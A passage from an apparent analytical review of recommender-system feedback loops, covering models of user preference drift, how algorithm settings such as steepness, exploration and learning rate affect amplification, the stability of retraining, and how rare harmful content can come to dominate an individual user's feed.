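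κ × inherent opinion + c × old opinion + (1 − κ − c) × recommended item

where κ is the anchor weight and c is the share of the old opinion that carries over.

Let −1 stand for gentle content and 1 for violent content, and take a user with an inherent opinion of 0.1, κ = 0.3, c = 0.2 and a feed that always shows 1. If the user clicks every time, their opinion rises from 0.10 to 0.55, then to 0.64, and settles at about 0.66, far above where it started. It would fall again if the feed turned gentle.

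A weak anchor may not produce a fixed point. Suppose reinforcement increases an interest by 5 per cent per step, and the anchor removes a fraction κ of the distance between the interest and its inherent level of 1. If κ is 0.02, the interest still grows by more than 3 per cent per step, without limit. If κ is 0.08, it settles at about 2.7 times the inherent level. The anchor stops this loop only if it is stronger than the reinforcement. Neither strength is known for real users.

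In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) looked to psychology for evidence of effects like these. They connect the anchor to hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return to a baseline after a change. In their equations, the user moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the baseline at every step, whatever the recommender shows.

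The opposing effect in their model is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. It moves the user a fixed fraction of the way toward the current item, even if the user disliked it at first. Their simulations use a strength of 0.1 for mere exposure and 0.01 for adaptation. With these strengths, if a recommender kept repeating one item, the user would end up 91 per cent of the way from the baseline to that item.

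The evidence for mere exposure is extensive. Curmei and colleagues cite a review of 200 studies, although many used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who couldn't read them. In one experiment closer to how a recommender works, people rated the shapes of fictitious products, and each extra viewing raised the rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase fell to 0.03 points.

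Experiments on hedonic adaptation found that people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 within the first minute, and their happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three short viewings. In another experiment, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen themselves fell by 4.5 points over three days.

These results support the idea that pleasure fades, but they don't establish an anchor. They measure how people tire of a particular song or picture, whereas the equation describes a taste for a whole kind of content returning to its old level even while the recommender keeps serving that content. Somebody can get bored with one street fight and still want to watch a different one. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite hedonic adaptation as grounds for their own anchor, so their model has the same gap in its evidence. Chee and colleagues also rely on an anchor in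 their work on penalising harm. An anchor is plausible, but its linear pull and the strength of that pull are modelling choices.

Curmei and colleagues prove that any mixture of the effects they model keeps tastes within limits, and they criticise Jiang and colleagues for predicting unlimited interest. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues note that their results also hold for interest measured on a limited scale, where degeneracy means approaching an end of the scale. Interest that goes to infinity then means that the chance of clicking approaches 100 per cent.

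Curmei and colleagues make a better objection elsewhere in the paper, that people whose consumption shifts almost entirely to one type of content are unlikely to resemble real users. But their own models sometimes produce this outcome. When mere exposure is the only effect modelled, a recommender that always picks the top-scoring item ends up repeating one item, and the user's tastes converge to it. They also didn't test any of their models on data from a deployed system.

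### Boredom and aversion

Boredom counteracts reinforcement more directly, because exposure itself makes the content less appealing. In Curmei and colleagues' model, cycles of boredom arise from operant conditioning, in which people return to activities that went better than they expected and avoid those that went worse. The user compares each item with a weighted average of past experiences. If the item is better than that average, the user's tastes move toward it, and if it is worse, they move toward its opposite.

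Suppose a recommender always picks the item with the highest score. The first street fight exceeds the user's low expectations, so the user likes fights more, and the recommender shows another. Expectations rise until the fights no longer exceed them. Then one slightly dull fight disappoints the user and lowers their taste for fights. The next fight disappoints even more, because expectations adjust slowly, and the user's interest in fights falls almost to zero. Once expectations have fallen too, some other kind of content can exceed them, and the cycle starts again. The system corrects itself only after a period of amplification, and the user's next interest could be in something worse.

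These cycles have little basis in psychology. Most experiments on operant conditioning involve animals, and the researchers say they know of no psychological evidence for such oscillations in taste. They suggest that their equation may be at fault. They also had to assume that conditioning changes preferences, although the psychologists who developed the idea dealt only with behaviour.

There is at least some direct evidence that users get bored. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* cites research suggesting that users tire quickly of highly similar recommendations, and describes this as a negative feedback loop. It also cites researchers, including Leqi and colleagues (2021), who have designed recommenders to reduce the losses that boredom causes. A platform that wants engagement has reason to work around boredom, which can remove the correction that boredom provides.

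Suppose each street fight adds one unit of boredom, and half of all boredom fades before the next step. The user's boredom just before each fight is about 1 if the recommender shows a fight at every step, but only about 0.07 if it shows one at every fourth step. Spacing the fights out therefore keeps them attractive indefinitely. This kind of satiation limits how many fights the user sees in a row, but it doesn't weaken the user's underlying taste for them.

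Aversion to extreme content may not stop the loop, because it moves a person away from the content but not necessarily back toward where they started. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, a preprint by an independent researcher, models people with opinions between −1 and 1. Content within 0.3 of a person's opinion attracts them, content 0.3 to 0.9 away has no effect, and content further away repels them.

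Once the population has split into two opposing groups, the speed at which each group moves outward depends on its distance from the centre multiplied by the share of its content that comes from the other group. On a platform that ignores opinions when choosing content, that share stays at one half, so the groups speed up as they move apart. In the simulations, people on this platform ended up at the very ends of the opinion scale. On a platform that favours similar opinions, the share shrinks as the groups separate. People saw less of the content that repelled them, and their average distance from the centre reached only about 0.79 by the end of the simulation.

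Without repulsion, the model gave the familiar result that a neutral platform reduces divisions and a similarity-driven one preserves them. Assuming repulsion therefore reverses the ranking of the two designs, and Araújo calls the evidence for it mixed. Studies that follow social networks over time support repulsion, while controlled laboratory experiments find little sign of it. The model concerns opinions about other people's views, so it may not apply to someone who simply finds violence unpleasant.

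### Users who notice that they are changing

In all the models so far, users react to content without monitoring how it changes their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh add a "reactive" user, who checks after each step how far their opinion has moved from their inherent opinion. If the distance reaches a set tolerance, the user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number. When they don't click, their next opinion depends only on their inherent opinion and their previous one (or their friends' opinions).

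The earlier example has an inherent opinion of 0.1 and a feed that always shows 1. If the tolerance is 0.3 and the user halves the click probability whenever the opinion moves outside it, the first click takes the opinion to 0.55 and the probability falls from 100 to 50 per cent. One skipped recommendation brings the opinion back to 0.28, within the tolerance. Every later click pushes the opinion out again and halves the probability again, so after ten clicks the probability is about 0.1 per cent.

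The paper proves that the probability falls to zero whenever constant clicking would push the opinion beyond the tolerance. Without social influence, the opinion then returns to 0.1. The loop stops completely, but only because the user has in effect left. The rule never lets the probability rise again, even after the opinion recovers. A user prefers this strategy to steady clicking only if they value keeping their opinion enough relative to enjoying the content.

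In the model, users always remember their inherent opinion and always want to return to it. As evidence that such users exist, the paper cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically when they use recommenders. The surveys show that some users think about the algorithm, but not that they can measure their own drift. Someone who has gradually come to enjoy violent videos may not see any drift to correct.

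The recommender can also influence a reactive user through friends. Suppose the user's friends share the inherent opinion of 0.1 but click on everything, so they settle at 0.66. If the weight c applies to the friends' opinions instead of the user's own old one, the reactive user ends up at about 0.33 without clicking on anything. This figure depends on another assumption in the analysis, that the anchor weighs at least as much as the friends do.

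## Which properties of the learning algorithm speed or slow the loop?

Even if the user's behaviour determines whether an interest grows without limit, as Jiang and colleagues hold, engineers can still affect how fast it grows and how much of the feed it takes up. A loop that needs only 50 videos to fill a feed with street fights could do so in an evening, but one that needs 100,000 may never affect anyone.

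### Steepness

In the two-video example, the system shows the street fight instead of the nature film with probability σ(2β*u*). The steepness β doesn't affect the path of the user vector *u*, because both videos move it equally. The table shows how the probability changes along that path for three values of β.

| Step | *u* | Fight's share, β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 57% | 65% | 77% |
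| 1 | 0.44 | 61% | 71% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 65% | 77% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 68% | 82% | 96% |

For the same change in *u*, the fight's share of the feed rises by 11 percentage points at β = 0.5 and by 19 at β = 2. At β = 10, the fight has 99.8 per cent of the feed from the start, so the loop can add very little when the recommender is very steep. Since only the product of β and *u* matters, doubling *u* has the same effect on the feed as doubling β. The choice of videos therefore becomes steeper as the user vector grows, even if engineers leave β unchanged.

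With more items, β also affects the user vector, because it determines which items the system learns from. Kalimeris and colleagues ran their simulations with β at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A higher β slowed the growth of the user vector on the synthetic data but sped it up on the film and song data. In both cases, a higher β made recommendations narrow faster toward the items that matched the user's initial tastes. The researchers attribute the narrowing to the system behaving more like one that always picks the top item, but they don't explain why the effect on growth differed between the synthetic data and the film and song data.

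The drift function suggests a reason for the split between the synthetic and real data. An item's contribution to the growth of the norm is its gap multiplied by its score. With γ = 0.5, this product is about 0.02 at a score of 0.2 and 0.12 at 0.8. It peaks at a score of about 0.84, then falls as the drift fades, reaching about 0.01 at a score of 2. A higher β shifts recommendations toward higher scores, which speeds growth below the peak and slows it above the peak. The split would follow if scores were mostly above the peak in the synthetic data and mostly below it in the real data. On this account, a recommender with a high β can fill a feed with one kind of content while changing the user's estimated tastes relatively little.

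Steepness can also affect different populations differently. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users and content with 21 different stances on one topic. The recommender scored content by the user's past likes and watch time and by its overall popularity, then chose by softmax, with steepness ranging from 2 to 20. Users kept a mild attachment to their initial opinions. When most users started near neutral, a steeper softmax generally pushed opinions apart. Toward the top of the range, the average distance from the mean opinion rose by about 34 per cent over a run, and the average squared opinion, which measures extremism, rose by about 69 per cent.

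When the population started out divided into two camps, both measures fell at every steepness. It isn't clear that steeper choice strengthened this effect, because the paper reports that the population became less polarised as steepness increased but also that all the measures mostly rose. There was also an exception among the neutral populations at a steepness of 14, where one piece of content sometimes became so popular that the recommender showed it to everybody. In one such run, opinions gathered around its mild stance.

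### Accuracy and exploration

Jiang and colleagues argue that better predictions can speed the loop for users whose interests reinforce themselves. A recommender that predicts those interests exactly and always shows the top items takes the user to extremes fastest, provided that the fastest-growing interests already rank highest.

They compared five recommenders, each showing 5 of 100 items per step for 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs:

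- Random picks items without regard to interest.
- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, first shows every item once. It then ranks items by their click rate plus a bonus for having appeared rarely. At step 1,000, the bonus is about 1.5 for an item that has appeared 10 times and 0.15 for one that has appeared every time.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each item's click rate, draws a value from each distribution, and shows the items with the highest draws.
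- The Oracle knows the user's current interests and shows the five highest.
- The Optimal Oracle knows how much each reaction changes the user's interest, δ, and shows the five items with the largest δ.

Speed was measured as the distance between the user's current and initial interests, divided by the number of steps. The Optimal Oracle was fastest by far, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. The paper's long-run formula gives a distance of about 0.021 per step for the Optimal Oracle and 0.003 for Random, a ratio of seven. The true ratio is probably closer to ten, because the formula includes items with a negative δ, which the previous section showed to be self-limiting.

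This measure counts growing dislike as well as growing interest. If a user starts with an interest of −0.5 in an item, they click on it only 38 per cent of the time, so showing it usually lowers their interest further. The Optimal Oracle keeps showing it if the item's δ is large. Jiang and colleagues describe this recommender as maximising long-term engagement, but showing items that the user will soon never click on can't do that. Part of the Oracle's lead comes from increasing users' dislike of items that a system that learned from clicks would stop showing.

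Exploration means showing items other than those that currently look best. It usually slows the loop by spreading exposure over more items, but it can also help a recommender find the content that changes the user fastest. Suppose an Oracle has one slot to fill, and the user's interest is 0.9 in cooking videos (δ = 0.001) and 0.8 in street fights (δ = 0.01). Without noise, the Oracle shows only cooking, and interest in cooking rises by about 0.0004 per video. If a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 is added to each estimate, a fight video wins the slot about one time in eight at first. Each fight video shown raises interest in fights by about 0.004 on average, roughly ten times the increase from a cooking video. If both interests follow these averages, interest in fights overtakes interest in cooking after a little over 40 fight videos.

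In the simulation, Jiang and colleagues also found that interests moved toward extremes faster with a little noise in the Oracle's estimates than with none. Increasing the noise further slowed this movement. So a small amount of exploration can be worse than none. Even a lot of exploration may only delay the loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich tested an algorithm that chose at random in a tenth of the steps and another that always chose at random. The loop appeared under both, though much more slowly under fully random choice.

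### A growing pool of items

If interest in an item grows each time it appears, a platform could limit how often any item appears. The platform would then need a steady supply of new items. If it shows five items per step and each item at most 20 times, it uses up one item every four steps on average, so the pool has to grow at least in proportion to time.

The remedy proposed by Jiang and colleagues requires a fixed limit on exposure to each item, which is possible only if the pool grows at least linearly. Their argument for this goes too far, claiming that slower growth would force the system to show at least one item infinitely often. The system could instead show each new item until the next one arrived and then drop it forever. If the gaps between arrivals kept lengthening, every item would appear a finite number of times, but there would be no upper limit on that number.

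The simulation started with a pool of 100 items and compared no growth, growth with the square root of time, and linear growth over 10,000 steps. With square-root growth, the pool had 600 items at the end, and each had appeared 83 times on average. With linear growth, it had 50,100 items, which had appeared about once each on average. Linear growth stopped the runaway interests under Thompson sampling, but no growth rate stopped them under either Oracle, because both Oracles kept recommending the same items and recommended few of the new ones.

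Random and UCB appeared to stop even with square-root growth, although UCB still had a slight upward trend. Random may have appeared to stop only because too few steps had passed. One of the original items would appear about 130 times in 10,000 steps but about 1,800 times in a million, giving a self-reinforcing interest many more chances to grow.

When the pool's size was fixed, a larger pool slowed the loop under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling, which had more to explore, but sped it up under both Oracles. With more items to choose from, the Optimal Oracle could find ones with an even larger δ.

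All of this assumes that interest in one item does not affect interest in another. But a viewer who has come to enjoy videos of street fights will probably enjoy new ones too, and a video platform may receive thousands of them every day. In the model of Kalimeris and colleagues, a new fight video immediately gets the same score as old ones with the same features. A growing pool of videos would then protect the user only if it brought in new kinds of content.

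### Learning rate

Kalimeris and colleagues compared four schedules for the learning rate η, using simulated users initially drawn to problematic content. The first schedule kept η at 1. Two others lowered it every 20 steps, to 1/(1 + n) or 1/(1 + √n) after n blocks of steps. The last gave each entry of the user vector its own rate, one divided by the entry's current value, so strong tastes changed more slowly than weak ones.

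When the system adjusted less to each reaction, the user vector grew less and the feed narrowed less. The paper's explanation is that such a system doesn't actively change what it shows, so the feed stays more varied despite the loop.

How much a falling learning rate helps depends on how strongly the user drifts. In the two-video example with γ = 0.5, the first 20 steps are the same under all three of the schedules that start at 1. By then *u* is 1.70, and at β = 1 the fight video takes up 97 per cent of the feed, so the slowdown comes too late. With γ = 0.01, reaching *u* = 2 takes about 100,000 steps under the square-root schedule, compared with about 2,700 at a constant rate. Under the 1/(1 + n) schedule, it takes longer than a human lifetime. The growth still never stops under either schedule, because the rates add up to infinity.

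The fourth schedule lowers the learning rate only for strong tastes. An entry of 0.3 gets a rate of 3.3, more than three times the constant rate. In the two-video example, the first step would take *u* from 0.30 to 0.75, nearly as far as the constant schedule gets in three steps. The formula also gives a negative rate for a negative entry, which would reverse the update, so it needs at least an absolute value to work for people with dislikes. The simulation avoided this problem at the start by giving users only positive entries.

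Kalimeris and colleagues didn't test these schedules on a live platform because they considered it infeasible to change such parameters in a production system. A lower learning rate also delays the recommender's response when a user turns away from harmful content.

### Model size and type

When Kalimeris and colleagues compared models with 5, 15, 30 and 60 features, the user vector grew only slightly faster in the larger ones, as long as the items weren't concentrated in one direction. The difference could have been bigger, since a larger model can describe tastes in more detail, which might make it better at finding and reinforcing them.

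Even this small effect may come from the length of the initial vector rather than the size of the model. If each entry is a random number between −0.3 and 0.3, a vector with 5 entries has a typical length of about 0.4, and one with 60 entries about 1.3. The initial tastes would then be stronger in larger models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of stronger tastes from that of more features.

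The way a recommender matches posts to users can also speed up one part of the loop while slowing another. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) compared matching by opinion, which recommends posts close to the user's own views, with matching by shared connections in the social network. Matching by opinion isolated individuals among like-minded people sooner. It delayed the split of the whole population into opposing camps but made that split more intense in the end.

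Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied a loop in which users' tastes don't change. They used about a million film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and retrained three algorithms over 20 rounds. One recommended the most popular films, one based its recommendations on users with similar ratings, and one, BPR, was a factorisation model with 50 features. In each round, simulated users picked films from their recommendations, favouring those higher on the list, and their choices became training data for the next round.

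Recommendations shifted toward popular films under all three algorithms. The shift was steepest for BPR, which also lost much of its initially wide coverage of the catalogue. The study leaves the cause to future work. The recorded tastes of women, who made up 28 per cent of the users, moved further from their starting point than those of men.

Mansoury and colleagues point out that it was the system's picture of people's tastes that changed, since the simulation had no separate tastes to change. The simulation also left little room for correction. As printed, their formula for a simulated rating multiplies the film's average rating by the spread of the user's ratings, then adds the user's average. If both averages are 3.5 and the spread is 1, the result is 7, which the simulation caps at 5. At such values, users would give nearly everything the top rating, so the two algorithms that use ratings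 or popularity would get very little evidence of dislike.

### Does repeated retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, but this changes the predictions and so changes the data again. The paper analyzes when repeated retraining reaches a stable point, where retraining on the data that a model produces returns the same model.

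Their main theorem uses three numbers. The first, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

distance between the two sets of data ≤ ε × distance between the two models

The distance between data sets is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The second number, *c*, is the minimum curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The third, *L*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. (The paper writes γ and β for *c* and *L*, but those letters have other meanings here.) If one retrains two different models, then

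distance after retraining ≤ (ε × *L* / *c*) × distance before

If ε < *c*/*L*, the factor is below 1 and retraining always converges to a single stable point. If the factor is one half, ten rounds reduce any initial distance from that point to about a thousandth of its size.

This example adapts one from the paper to the two videos. Suppose the system predicts a chance of 0.5 + θ that the user will like the fight, and the true chance is 0.6 + 0.3θ, so that each extra point in the prediction raises the true chance by 0.3 points. Starting from θ = 0, the system observes a chance of 60 per cent and retrains to predict it. The true chance then rises to 63 per cent, then to 63.9, and settles at about 64.3, which is 4.3 points above where it started.

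Retraining can also fail to converge. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that convergence can fail if any one of their conditions is missing. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates this, and both *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still describe a limit on how much the data respond as part of the standard condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows, however, that retraining can converge without a convex loss if one changes the assumption about how the data respond.

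Kalimeris and colleagues say that many real recommenders, including those based on matrix factorisation, don't meet this framework's requirements. They don't specify which requirements fail, but the two-video example shows at least two that do.

The first is the limit on how strongly the data respond to the prediction. Their user always leans further than predicted, so near *u* = 0 a one-point rise in the prediction raises the true chance by more than one point. If the system fully retrains after each round instead of taking small steps, *u* goes from 0.30 to 0.90, then to 1.70 and 1.84. For a user with almost no lean, each retraining multiplies *u* by about 1 + 4.7γ, so retraining moves models apart for any positive drift γ, however small.

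The second is the curvature of the recommender's loss, which is 0.25 at *u* = 0, about 0.1 at *u* = 2 and less than 0.02 at *u* = 4, so it has no positive lower bound that holds for every *u*. With several features, the loss from a single video is also flat in some directions, because the reaction gives no information about features the video lacks.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty on the model's parameters to supply curvature. In the two-video example with γ = 0.5, a penalty of 0.05*u*² would stop the growth at *u* = 1.05. With β = 1, the feed would still be 89 per cent fights. The penalty would have to exceed about 0.29*u*² to bring every user back to zero, and would then also suppress users' real tastes.

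Another assumption is that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This fails when users' tastes depend on what they have already watched. Someone who has watched a thousand fights may react differently to the same recommendations than they did the first time. The assumption holds in the user model of Kalimeris and colleagues, where tastes depend only on the current user vector, but not in that of Jiang and colleagues.

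Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a system that takes one gradient step at a time, as the recommender in the two-video example does. The condition for convergence then depends on the learning rate, η. If *c* and *L* are both 1, their theorem guarantees convergence for ε below 0.20 when η = 1, and for ε below about 0.43 when η = 0.1. Smaller steps extend the guarantee to users who respond more strongly, but no step size helps if the response is too strong.

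### How quickly a production system learns

Companies have a commercial reason to make their recommenders learn quickly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper from TikTok's developer, ByteDance, describes a system built for this purpose. The paper notes that a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next, so the model should learn from new reactions as close to real time as possible. It names a commercial product that uses the system, BytePlus Recommend, but doesn't mention TikTok.

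Monolith records clicks and likes in one stream and the features of users and items in another. A program matches each reaction to the recommendation that caused it, and the training servers learn from the result straight away. They send the updated numbers for individual users and items to the servers that make recommendations about once a minute. These numbers play the same role as the user vector in the simpler models. The training servers send the rest of the neural network only once a day, when traffic is low, because it changes more slowly.

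How often a system publishes updates is separate from its learning rate, so a system that learns in small steps can still publish them every minute. With overnight updates, somebody who watched 20 street-fight videos in an evening would get recommendations based on the same user vector all evening. With updates every minute, watching or skipping the first few videos could affect the recommendations that followed.

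Liu and colleagues tested different intervals between model updates on a public dataset of advertising clicks. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was 79.66 per cent with updates every five hours, 79.78 with hourly updates and 79.80 with updates every half hour, compared with about 79.4 for a model that didn't learn from the new data. In a seven-day experiment on one of ByteDance's live advertising models, the reported improvement from online training was between 14 and 18 per cent.

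These tests show that fast updates improve predictions, but they don't measure how the user's tastes change. A recommender could predict better because it has caught up with a change in the user, or because its recommendations have made the user easier to predict. In the two-video example, the user's true chance of liking the fight rises from 71 to 89 per cent as *u* goes from 0.3 to 2, so the error rate of a system that always predicted a like would fall from 29 to 11 per cent.

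## How does rare harmful content come to fill one user's recommendations?

If one video in a thousand shows a street fight, a recommender that picked at random would show a fight about once in a thousand videos. One that ranks by score can show far more. Under the softmax rule, where each item's weight is e^(β*s*), the shares of harmful and ordinary content in a user's feed are related as follows:

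harmful share / ordinary share = (α / (1 − α)) × (average harmful weight / average ordinary weight)

A platform that removes harmful content lowers the first factor. The second depends on the user, and the loop can raise it, so the harmful share can differ widely between users. In a Meta study of 1,149 teenagers on Instagram, material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5 per cent of what the 223 with frequent body dissatisfaction saw and 3.3 per cent of what the others saw, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. The researchers couldn't establish whether the content caused the dissatisfaction or the reverse.

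### Removing nine harmful videos in ten

Kalimeris and colleagues tested whether removing harmful content protects a user who is already drawn to it. In their synthetic catalogue of 100,000 items with 15 features each, every feature of an ordinary item was a random number between −1 and 0.8, and every feature of a harmful item lay between 0.8 and 1. The high values represent classifier scores, which platforms often use as features, and a high score means that a post probably contains violence or nudity. All the users started with a positive entry for every feature. The researchers lowered the prevalence α in stages from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which cut the number of harmful items from about 1,000 to about 100.

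At every prevalence they tried, the chance that the next recommendation would be harmful kept rising as the user interacted with the system.

A simplified calculation shows why removal helps so little. Suppose all 15 entries of the user vector are equal and β is 1. If each entry is 0.15, a typical harmful item scores 15 × 0.15 × 0.9, or about 2.0, while ordinary items score about −0.2 on average. The table shows what happens as the entries grow.

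| Each entry of *u* | Typical harmful score | Harmful share of feed, α = 1% | Harmful share of feed, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.0 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 4.1 | 43% | 7% |
| 0.45 | 6.1 | 85% | 36% |
| 0.60 | 8.1 | 98% | 80% |

Removing nine in ten harmful items makes a large difference at first. But the feedback loop cancels it once each entry of the user vector has grown by about another 0.17, because the weights rise exponentially with the scores. Removal therefore delays the rise in harmful recommendations, for a time that depends on how fast the user vector grows.

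The model also lets the same item appear any number of times, so 100 harmful videos can fill a feed forever. On a platform that never repeated a video, a user who watched 50 harmful videos a day would run out in two days. After that, the supply of new uploads would limit the harmful share of the feed, and prevalence would matter more than it does in the simulation.

### Borderline videos as a bridge

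Kalimeris and colleagues also tracked the ordinary items that best matched the user's initial vector. They describe these items as a "bridge" to the harmful ones, and suggest that on a real platform they could be borderline videos that introduce people to worse material. Because a like raises the scores of similar videos, liking boxing matches can lead to recommendations of street fights before the user has seen any.

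In the simplified calculation, about 98 per cent of the growth in the first step comes from ordinary items rather than harmful ones. The harmful items have a score of 2.0, where the drift has largely faded, so with γ = 0.5 the user likes them only about half a percentage point more often than predicted. For an ordinary item with a score of 0.5, the gap is 17 percentage points.

Roughly three quarters of that growth comes from ordinary items with negative scores, not from borderline items. The user rejects these ordinary items even more often than the system predicts. As with the nature film in the two-video example, passing over gentle videos pushes the estimate toward violence. Taking down borderline videos might therefore slow this loop less than calling them a "bridge" suggests.

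Steepness affects how readily recommendations reach rare items. Kalimeris and colleagues illustrate this with items that have only two features. The first is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The second lies between −1 and 0.8 for 90 per cent of items and between 0.8 and 1 for the remaining 10 per cent, which represent rare content. The user initially likes the second feature. After 100 steps with a steepness of β = 2, recommendations had begun to concentrate on the rare items. With β = 0.5, they had gathered at the boundary without efficiently reaching the rare items beyond it.

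The numbers in this description can't be quite right. The band from 0.8 to 1 is a tenth of the whole range, so putting a tenth of the items there spreads them evenly, and the recommender would have no boundary to stall at. If the band held 1 per cent of the items and the second entry of the user vector had reached 2, the rare items would get about 10 per cent of recommendations at β = 2 and about 2 per cent at β = 0.5. These figures fit the paper's account better and support its point about steepness.

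### Where the harmful items sit

The rise in the main experiment depends heavily on harmful items being extreme on all 15 features. When the entries of *u* are 0.15, each feature multiplies the average weight of a harmful item relative to an ordinary one by about 1.16, and all 15 together multiply it by about 9. If harmful items stood out on only one feature and resembled ordinary items on the rest, their share at a prevalence of 1 per cent would be 1.2 per cent at first and only 1.7 per cent when the entries reached 0.6. The user would need a very strong taste for that one feature before harmful items filled the recommendations.

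The users are also unusual, since only one in 32,768 would start with 15 positive entries if each entry were equally likely to be positive or negative. Kalimeris and colleagues chose them deliberately, to study people already attracted to harmful content. For a user whose entries are all −0.15, harmful items make up about 0.1 per cent of recommendations at a prevalence of 1 per cent, and the same loop then reduces that share further. Users with mixed tastes are drawn toward items with a similar mix of features, which are ordinary items because harmful ones are high on every feature.

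The experiment therefore supports the claim that the rarity of harmful content gives little lasting protection to a user whose tastes already favor it, provided that the features distinguish this content from the rest and the user reacts to it more strongly than the system predicts.

### Users who pass the content over

In a different model, the same kind of rare content gradually becomes less visible. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) examines why automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with more extreme videos, even though records of real browsing suggest that recommendations aren't the main route to them.

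The simulation has 600 users, ranked politically from left to right, and 600 items. The far left and far right topics have 75 items each, the left and right 125 each, and the centre 200. Each item has a fixed utility for each user, which is how much it appeals to that user. Extreme items have high utility for a few users and very little for everyone else.

The recommender finds the ten users whose histories most resemble the current user's and scores each item by how many of them have consumed it, giving more weight to closer matches. It then offers 20 items that the user hasn't consumed. To give the recommender data, the researchers first let all the users choose according to utility, an average of about 60 times each. Then they repeatedly picked a user, replaced that user's history with a single item, and observed what followed.

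In the first simulation, the user picked at random from the 20 recommendations. Wherever the user started, the share of extreme items rose. For users who started with one far-right item, far-right content rose from about 13 per cent of recommendations, close to its 12.5 per cent share of the catalogue, to about 17 per cent in 20 steps.

Overlapping viewing histories may explain the rise. Two people who have each watched 30 of the 75 far-right items will share 12 on average, while two people who have each watched 30 of the 200 centre items will share only 4.5. Fans of a small topic therefore look very similar, which makes it easier for the recommender to match a new user with several of them at once.

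In the second simulation, the user's probability of choosing an item was proportional to its utility. If 3 of the 20 recommendations are far-right items with a utility of 0.1 for this user, and the other 17 have a utility of 1, the user picks a far-right item less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for somebody choosing at random. Users who started with a centre item were rarely shown extreme items and rarely chose them.

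The recommender in this model doesn't record refusals, so an item the user saw and ignored looks the same in the data as one that never appeared. The recommender can still correct itself, but only if the user finds something else worth picking. Each centre video they pick makes their history more like those of other centrists, whose choices then shape the next recommendations.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call a topic amplified if the user consumes more of it with the recommender than they would by choosing from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. By that measure, neither extreme topic was amplified in any group, including users who started with a far-right item. But the measure doesn't track change over time. If a fan would have chosen far-right content 60 per cent of the time without a recommender, the topic would count as deamplified even if its share of their consumption rose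 from 20 to 50 per cent with one. Such fans may also see little of the topic twenty steps after losing their history simply because the recommender has had little time to learn about them.

Utilities never change in this model, so it leaves out the drift that drives the feedback loop in the model of Kalimeris and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the Kalimeris model concerns people who like the content and come to like it more, while this one mostly concerns people who have little use for it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested only one set of parameters and describe their paper as similar to an existence proof, showing that a simple model can reproduce both findings. They also stress that the effect comes from how few people a topic appeals to, so it would apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry.

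### Films and fan fiction with content warnings

Data on real preferences show a pattern similar to the second simulation's, at least before any loop has begun. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) combined about 23 million MovieLens ratings with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a site where people vote on whether a film contains potentially upsetting content. They counted a warning if at least 75 per cent of votes were yes. Their second dataset covers about 306,000 stories from the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, with nearly 46 million "kudos" (the site's likes) and 36 categories of warning.

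For 1,000 users from each dataset, the researchers compared the share of warned items in the top 100 recommendations with the share in the user's own history. For films, the history was the quarter that the user had rated highest. The score was the relative difference between the two shares, so if 30 per cent of a user's history and 24 per cent of the recommendations carried a warning for blood, the score would be −20 per cent.

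On average, the two personalised recommenders, both based on matrix factorisation, recommended fewer warned items than the users' histories contained, and they scored lowest of the methods tested. For films, a recommender that showed everyone the films with the best average ratings scored highest. For fan fiction, random recommendations scored highest overall, but recommending the most-liked stories increased pornography slightly more than random choice did. Pornographic stories averaged about 35 more likes than others, which helps explain this.

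The result for films is harder to explain. Kovacs and colleagues attribute it to the popularity of films with warnings, but seven of the ten most common warnings in their data are associated with lower ratings. Overall averages can also differ from individual preferences. Films with a warning for blood or gore have lower ratings overall, yet 57 per cent of the sampled users rated them higher than films without the warning.

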